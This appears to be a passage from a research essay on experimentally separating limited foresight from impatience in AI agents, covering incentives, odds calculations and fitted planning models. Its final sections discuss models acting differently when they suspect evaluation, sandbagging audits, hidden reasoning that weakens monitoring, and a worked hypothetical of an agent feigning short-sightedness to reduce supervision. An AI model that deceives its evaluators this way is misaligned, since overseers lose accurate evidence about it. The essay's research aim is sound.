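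Everitt and colleagues also tried to motivate Gemini 2.0 Flash directly. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than it could have.

These results come from models that are now obsolete. The newest of the eight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but couldn't evaluate them systematically because the models often made up the simulator's replies.

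The later maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues show why an ability estimate is necessary. Their reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose fewer correct moves in larger mazes, in mazes with more walls and at greater distances from the goal. An observer who saw only this behavior might conclude that the model cared less about distant goals, but it may only have found the longer routes harder to work out. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to read the model's plans from its activations. Before the model reasoned in writing, its activations contained more information about moves several steps ahead, and afterwards they contained more about the next move.

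### Adapting the formula to delayed rewards

The same formula could measure how much of a foreseeable later gain an agent pursues, though nobody appears to have run this version. The experimenter would first test, with no delay, how reliably the agent can work out where each action leads, compare the totals and carry out the later steps. The experimenter would then use these results to calculate what a perfectly patient agent with the same abilities would earn.

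The random baseline needs to change. In the choice between 10 and 30, an agent that picks at random earns 20 on average, so an agent that always takes the 10 would score below zero. It is clearer to compare the agent with one that always takes the immediate reward:

score = (actual total − immediate total) / (attainable total − immediate total)

Suppose an agent finds the 30 in 80 percent of the ability tests and sees only the 10 in the rest. If it were perfectly patient, it would earn 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 on average. If it waits in only 40 percent of trials, it earns 18 on average, and its score is (18 − 10)/(26 − 10) = 0.5, which means it pursued half of the gain it could find.

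The agent with γ = 0.5 and full lookahead always takes the 10, so its score is 0. The patient agent with depth 2 has no score, because its attainable total is 10 and the formula divides zero by zero. This is appropriate, since an agent that can't find the later reward gives no evidence about how much it values that reward. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that definitions comparing a model with an ideal pursuer of its goal have a related problem when the model can't reach that goal.

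A low score doesn't prove impatience, because the agent may not think to trace the consequences in the main task. As in the box experiment, the experimenter could run the task with and without the delay and calculate the score for each. If the score is 0.9 without the delay and 0.1 with it, the delay matters. If both scores are low, the agent has some other problem.

The ability tests also have to use the same stakes as the main task. If the agent makes little effort in the tests and more in the main task, its estimated attainable total will be too low and its score can exceed 1.

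### Offering money to a language model

Unlike the students in Nairobi, who could spend their bonus, a language model receives only a sentence about money, and such sentences seem to have little effect on how well it works. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised five models a tip of $1,000 or $1 trillion for correct answers to difficult science and engineering questions. Neither amount had a meaningful overall effect. Scores on individual questions sometimes rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points, but with 25 trials per question, chance alone would produce some changes that large.

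Newer models responded no more strongly to payment. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6 percent when the prompt offered 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1 percent when it ruled out payment. The researchers conclude that a language model always makes its maximum effort. That conclusion is too strong for models that decide how long to reason. The experiment left them little room to increase their effort, because it set adjustable models to high effort and counted any response over 2,048 tokens as wrong.

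Other incentives do change how much models write. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added short motivating or discouraging statements to a wide range of tasks for five older models. The threat of losing money consistently made answers longer. Telling a model that its task was meaningless made its answers shorter and worse. A promised reward of $1,000 had mixed effects on answer quality, but it made models more likely to choose that task over another. A threat of punishment also made them more likely to choose the task, so the models may have been responding to any sign that a task was important.

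Models compare stated sums quite consistently, as their answers to questions about delayed payments show, so an experimenter can vary a described reward to measure how much weight a model gives it. But multiplying every described reward by ten may not make the model try harder, so the experimenter should check by counting its tokens, as in a thinking-time experiment.

### Stakes that might matter to a model

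Success at the assigned task is a more natural stake than imaginary money, because developers train agents to achieve it. For example, a coding agent might have to fix as many failing tests as possible in a fixed number of steps. It could fix 10 immediately with a patch that blocks further changes, or spend three steps restructuring the code and fix 30. The experimenter could raise only the later gain by making more tests depend on the restructured code, or raise both gains by also adding tests that the patch would fix.

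The experimenter first has to check that the agent values larger gains. When there is no delay and nothing to work out, it should choose 30 repaired tests over 10, and 90 over 30. An agent that considers the job done after 10 tests won't respond to a larger later gain, whatever its foresight or patience.

An experimenter could also use outcomes that the model has favored in separate tests. Nahum and colleagues asked models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100, and in other sessions let them choose between two tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. An experimenter could let the model choose between doing a moderately favored task now and a strongly favored one several turns later.

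The ratings may partly reflect what people enjoy, since models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. But a stakes experiment only needs the ratings to predict what the model chooses when there is no delay. A more practical problem is that models also gave higher ratings to tasks they reported feeling able to do. The experimenter should therefore use tasks the model performs equally well, so that it doesn't choose the earlier task just because it is easier.

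Nahum and colleagues stopped each run after the model announced its choice, before it started the task. A test of patience should make the model complete the intervening turns and then give it the task it waited for. Ratings have no natural unit, so a task rated 80 isn't necessarily worth twice as much to the model as one rated 40. The experimenter could multiply both rewards by ten by offering ten tasks of each kind instead of one, after checking that the model prefers ten to one when neither involves a wait.

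## Which combination of results identifies the cause?

None of these manipulations identifies the cause of short-sighted behavior by itself, but each leaves a different set of explanations open, so an experimenter who tries several on the same agent can rule out more of them. For example, an agent that waits once the later reward is large enough may be impatient or may make noisy forecasts. An agent that chooses better after more thinking may be looking further ahead or making fewer careless errors.

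### Five agents in six conditions

The table shows which reward each of five kinds of agent would take when choosing between 10 now and 30 after three steps. In the first and last columns, nobody tells the agent about the later reward. The agent gets the stated outcome in a separate question outside the task, and the supplied consequences during the task. Without the delay, the agent must still reason through three steps.

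| | No help | Outcome stated | Delay removed | More thinking time | Consequences supplied | Later reward of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow: patient, depth 2 | Smaller | Larger | Smaller | Larger | Larger | Smaller |
| Discounting: full lookahead, γ = 0.5 | Smaller | Smaller | Larger | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Noisy: patient, α = 1 | Usually smaller | Larger | Usually smaller | Larger more often | Larger | Usually larger |
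| Knows but doesn't act: patient | Smaller | Larger | Smaller | Either | Smaller | Smaller |
| Test-aware: patient, acts short-sighted in tests | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Together, supplying the consequences and raising the later reward are enough to tell the shallow, discounting and noisy agents apart. Supplying the consequences changes the shallow and noisy agents' choices but not the discounting agent's. Raising the later reward to 90 changes the choice of the discounting agent, which values it at 11.25, and usually that of the noisy agent. It doesn't change the shallow agent's choice, because that agent still doesn't see the reward.

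Removing the delay is a useful second check, because only the discounting agent then reliably takes the larger reward. If its γ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would value the 90 at 0.09 and keep the 10, as the shallow agent does, but it would still take the larger reward if it didn't have to wait.

The agent that knows but doesn't act should do well on the separate question, where it only has to give the right answer, but badly in the task, even when it is shown the consequences. The discounting agent should do badly on both the question and the task.

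Thinking time separates the agents least well. It helps the shallow agent only if it adds enough steps, and it may or may not close a knowing-doing gap. The noisy agent's row in the table holds if the noise comes from simulating the task, since stating the outcome then removes it. If the agent is also unsure how much a stated future reward is worth, as Gershman and Bhui suppose people are, some noise will remain and its results will look more like the discounting agent's.

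The table leaves out a tenfold increase in both rewards, which would not change any of these rows.

### From results to odds

Real agents rarely match a row exactly, so an experimenter has to weigh the results. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that limited foresight and a short-horizon preference seem equally likely at first. The experimenter supplies the consequences, and the agent changes its choice, which has a probability of 0.8 under limited foresight and 0.2 under a short-horizon preference. The experimenter then raises only the later reward, and the agent doesn't change its choice, which has a probability of 0.7 under limited foresight and 0.2 under a short-horizon preference.

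If the two results are independent once the cause is fixed, the odds for limited foresight are

1 × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.2) = 4 × 3.5 = 14

Odds of 14 to 1 are a probability of 14/15, or about 93 percent. The final probability also depends on the starting odds. An experimenter who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a short-horizon preference would end with odds of 14 to 9 in favor of limited foresight, a probability of about 61 percent.

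The calculation also assumes only two possible causes. Suppose the experimenter splits limited foresight into a fixed depth and noisy forecasts, and gives these two and a short-horizon preference a prior probability of one third each. An agent with noisy forecasts responds to the supplied consequences with probability 0.8, but fails to respond to the larger reward with a probability of only, say, 0.3. If the agent responds to the consequences but not to the larger reward, the fixed depth has a probability of 67 percent, noisy forecasts 29 percent and the preference 5 percent. The experimenter can still be fairly confident that foresight is the problem, but not that the agent has a fixed depth.

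### When two results share a cause

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two results are independent. Among agents with a short-horizon preference, 20 percent change their choice when they see the consequences, perhaps because they read the table as a request to be patient. Also, 20 percent don't respond to the larger reward, perhaps because they are extremely impatient. If the two results are independent, only 4 percent of these agents show both.

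But the two results may well be related. An agent that hardly cares about the task's rewards might ignore a larger one and also follow any hint about what the experimenter wants. Suppose 12 percent of impatient agents would show both results, compared with 56 percent of shallow agents. The odds of limited foresight are then 0.56/0.12, or about 4.7, and its probability drops from 93 to 82 percent.

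In the extreme case, the two groups are identical, so every impatient agent that changed its choice in the first test would also ignore the larger reward. Only 70 percent of the shallow agents would, so the second result counts slightly against limited foresight. The odds of limited foresight are then 0.56/0.20 = 2.8, which is a probability of 74 percent, down from 80 percent after the first result.

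Tests that share a prompt, a format or a set of payoffs are especially likely to fail together. Running the same test again mostly measures how random the agent is. To get independent evidence about the cause, the experimenter has to change the task and the wording as well as the manipulation.

### Fitting both causes at once

Another approach is to fit one statistical model that includes both causes, as Abels and colleagues did with their Preference-Behavior Model. They applied it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three two-player games in which each player gets 10 tokens per round.

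In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the giver but more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, they draw on a stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much. The other player is a script, and the model's prompt includes the rule the script follows.

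The researchers also wrote 24 personas instructing the models to give different weights to their own earnings, the other player's earnings, equality and the environment. They added a control condition with no persona. Each model played 1,400 episodes per persona in each game.

The fitted model gives each action the probability

P = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·P(full) + ω·P(one)] + ε/11

Here P(full) is the probability that a planner considering all the remaining rounds would choose the action, and P(one) is the same probability for a planner considering only the present round. ω is the probability of planning only one step. ε is the probability of picking at random among the 11 possible amounts, from 0 to 10 tokens. The full planner discounts:

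value of an action = immediate gain + γ × (value of the best continuation)

At γ = 0, the second term disappears, so the full planner values every action exactly as the one-step planner does, and P(full) equals P(one). The expression in square brackets then has the same value for every ω, so no amount of data can show whether the agent ever looked ahead. Similarly, at ω = 1 the full planner has no influence, so every value of γ fits equally well.

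Between these extremes, the two parameters produce different behavior. Suppose an agent can lose 1 token now to gain G tokens in the next round. An agent with γ = 0.5 that always plans fully accepts whenever G is above 2. A patient agent with ω = 0.5 accepts any G above 1, but only in the half of its decisions where it looks ahead. The discounting agent therefore never accepts at G = 1.5 and always accepts at G = 4, while the patient agent accepts half the time at both. The data must include gains of several sizes to show this difference. Random choice makes the two agents harder to tell apart, because a discounting agent that chooses erratically may also accept about half the time near G = 2.

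Many rounds also provide little information about either parameter. In a one-round game, or in the last round of a longer one, there is no future to foresee or discount. If the other player always contributes the same amount to the public good, the model's present choice hardly affects what it can earn later. When the choices don't distinguish the two causes, the estimates depend on the researchers' prior assumptions, which favored patient, far-sighted agents, with an average γ of 0.8 and an average ω of 0.2.

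Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. It predicted choices well, beating a version that estimated what the agent wanted but assumed near-perfect planning. The preference weights it recovered tracked the personas closely, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. When all the parameters from one game were used in another, the model usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences. Parameters from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions in other games.

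These successes don't show that the model separates γ from ω. The comparison with near-perfect planning removed discounting, one-step planning, habit and random choice all at once, so random choice alone might account for much of the improvement. The model also allows only full planning or one-step planning. An agent that always looks two rounds ahead fits neither, and the fitting procedure might classify it as a moderate discounter.

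### Testing the tests

An experimenter can check a set of tests by applying it to agents whose settings are known. A search program with a fixed depth of 2 has limited foresight by construction, provided it doesn't estimate how good the position is where its search stops. The simplest way to build a discounting agent is to use a task small enough for a program to solve exactly by working backward from the end. The program can then act optimally for any discount factor γ.

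A learner trained with a fixed discount factor γ resembles a real AI agent more closely, but training doesn't always produce the behavior that γ implies. Some learners trained with γ = 0 still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma against a past self. The experimenter should therefore compare the learner's choices with the exact solution before relying on the learner.

Agents that fit the other rows of the table are also easy to build. Adding random errors to a program's forecasts gives a noisy agent. A program that works out the best action and then often plays a different one has a knowing-doing gap. A program that plays badly whenever the prompt contains a particular word imitates an agent that recognizes tests.

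The experimenter then runs every test on every program and checks whether the results recover each program's depth and discount factor. The programs should include settings that weren't used to design the tests. They should also include programs with γ = 0 and programs with a depth of 0, which make identical choices in an unaided task. From those choices alone, the experimenter should conclude that the two can't be told apart. If the tests confuse a depth of 2 with a γ of 0.5 in programs this simple, nobody should trust their results on a language model.

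This exercise also provides the probabilities needed to calculate the odds. Suppose the experimenter runs 50 shallow programs and 50 impatient ones. Telling the programs the consequences changes the choice of 40 shallow programs and 10 impatient ones, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Because the two results may be dependent, the experimenter also counts the programs that show both. If 28 shallow programs and 6 impatient ones do, the probability that an agent showing both results has limited foresight is 28/34, or 82 percent. These counts depend on the mix of programs, so the mix should resemble the range of agents the experimenter expects to test.

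After the experiments succeed on search programs, the experimenter should try them on language models with partly known settings, because search programs don't misread prompts, imitate people or look for hints. For example, the experimenter can force a model to pick whichever next move scores best, as Wang and colleagues did, or tell it which interest rate to apply, as Fish and colleagues did. A colleague who doesn't know the settings should then analyze the results. Researchers have used a similar approach to test methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten such methods.

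### More than one cause

An agent with both faults, a depth of 2 and a γ of 0.5, takes the smaller reward in every column of the table. Raising the later reward to 90 doesn't change its choice, because the agent doesn't foresee that reward. Removing the delay doesn't change it either, because the agent still can't plan through all three steps.

An experimenter who tries one manipulation at a time could easily conclude that this agent ignores what it knows. Combining manipulations reveals both faults. The agent takes the larger reward if the experimenter supplies the consequences and also either removes the delay or raises the later reward to 90. An agent that doesn't act on what it knows will probably take the 10 in both cases. The experimenter should therefore test pairs of manipulations and estimate the agent's depth and discount factor separately rather than choosing one label.

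The answer may also differ between domains. Abels and colleagues found large differences of this kind in preferences about other people. Models without a persona valued the other player's earnings about as much as their own on standard questionnaires, but gave those earnings almost no weight in the games. The gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, so poor planning across rounds can't fully explain it.

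Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game, where the intended weight was 1. Time preferences may vary just as much between tasks, so every manipulation should use the task in which the agent looked short-sighted, or a very similar one.

Training can produce both faults together. Suppose a developer trains a small agent from scratch with γ = 0. Looking ahead never increases its reward, so it may never learn to do it. Then it would neither foresee the later gain nor care about it. Tests of the finished agent would show both faults, but not that the objective caused the lack of foresight. To check, the developer could train a copy on the same task with γ = 1. If the copy learns to plan, the original objective was the obstacle. If it doesn't, its network may be too small, or the task may give it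 too little chance to learn.

A language model can learn to anticipate consequences from text before anyone trains it with rewards. Training it with γ = 0 might then leave this ability intact but stop the model from using it. The experimenter can check by asking a copy of the model to predict what will happen several steps later, with no reward depending on the answer.

### When the agent recognizes the test

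All of these inferences assume that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

That report covers AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

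A model may be able to recognize a test without thinking about it, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether four models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can. A model that does think about being tested does not necessarily act differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tasks were long, and the agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted it in opposite directions.

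An agent's guess about what the experimenter is measuring can bias a test of short-sightedness. The agent may take the 10 if it thinks the test measures speed, but wait for the 30 if it thinks the test measures patience. An experimenter could give different groups of runs different descriptions of the test's purpose and measure how much the choices change.

For some models, a general warning may be enough. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs in one test environment. The rate dropped to 7 percent after one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls its results very tentative, and the added line may have worked as a hint about what the benchmark measured.

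*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it, the same direction of change as in the shortcut experiment. Both findings concern safety and rule-breaking, not patience, but a model that behaves better under observation might also look more patient.

A far-sighted agent could instead have a reason to look short-sighted. People may supervise an agent less closely if they believe it can't plan or doesn't care about the future. Suppose a patient agent expects to gain something later, worth 25 to it, if the experimenter reaches that conclusion. It gives up 20 by taking the 10 instead of the 30, so the deception leaves it 5 better off. An agent with limited foresight would be unlikely to think of this, and one that discounts heavily would not find it worthwhile, so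 an agent that looked short-sighted for this reason would have an unusually long horizon. Nobody appears to have caught a model doing this in a test of time preferences.

If an agent did this, each test would lose some of its meaning:

- In a stated-outcome test, taking the smaller reward would no longer be evidence of impatience.
- With the delay removed, a wrong choice would no longer be evidence of limited foresight, because the agent could make the mistake on purpose. The same goes for a failed capability check.
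- Extra thinking time could make the agent choose the smaller reward more often, since it would have longer to notice the test.
- When the experimenter supplies the consequences, the agent could ignore them to look impatient or respond to them to look as if it had lacked foresight.
- The agent could also pick the later reward at which it starts to wait, and so choose the discount factor that the experimenter infers.

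The immediate-sacrifice task gives more reliable evidence. An agent can fail on purpose, but it can't fake the ability to reliably find a hidden later gain. If it finds the gain and accepts the loss across many varied tasks, it probably has foresight. Its patience is less certain, since it may be waiting only because somebody is watching.

More tests of the same kind can't distinguish limited foresight from a perfect imitation of it, because the results are equally likely under both. Suppose an experimenter starts with probabilities of 45 percent for limited foresight, 45 percent for a short-horizon preference and 10 percent for a far-sighted agent that perfectly imitates limited foresight. After the two results in the earlier calculation of odds, the probabilities are 77 percent for limited foresight, 6 percent for the preference and 17 percent for the imitation. The imitation becomes more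 likely because the results rule out most of the agents with a short-horizon preference.

Reading the agent's written reasoning helps less than it used to. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability could work out a gain three steps away without mentioning it, so the gain's absence from its written reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't foresee the gain. According to the same report, OpenAI found that agents write much less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

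A better remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model will behave after release. An experimenter studying short-sightedness could take records of long coding jobs, find points where the choice was between a quick patch and a slower but better repair, and let the agent continue from there. The experimenter could also present the same choice as an obvious puzzle with points. If the agent chooses the slower repair in the realistic version but the smaller, earlier reward in the puzzle, the puzzle is a poor guide to both the agent's foresight and its preferences.
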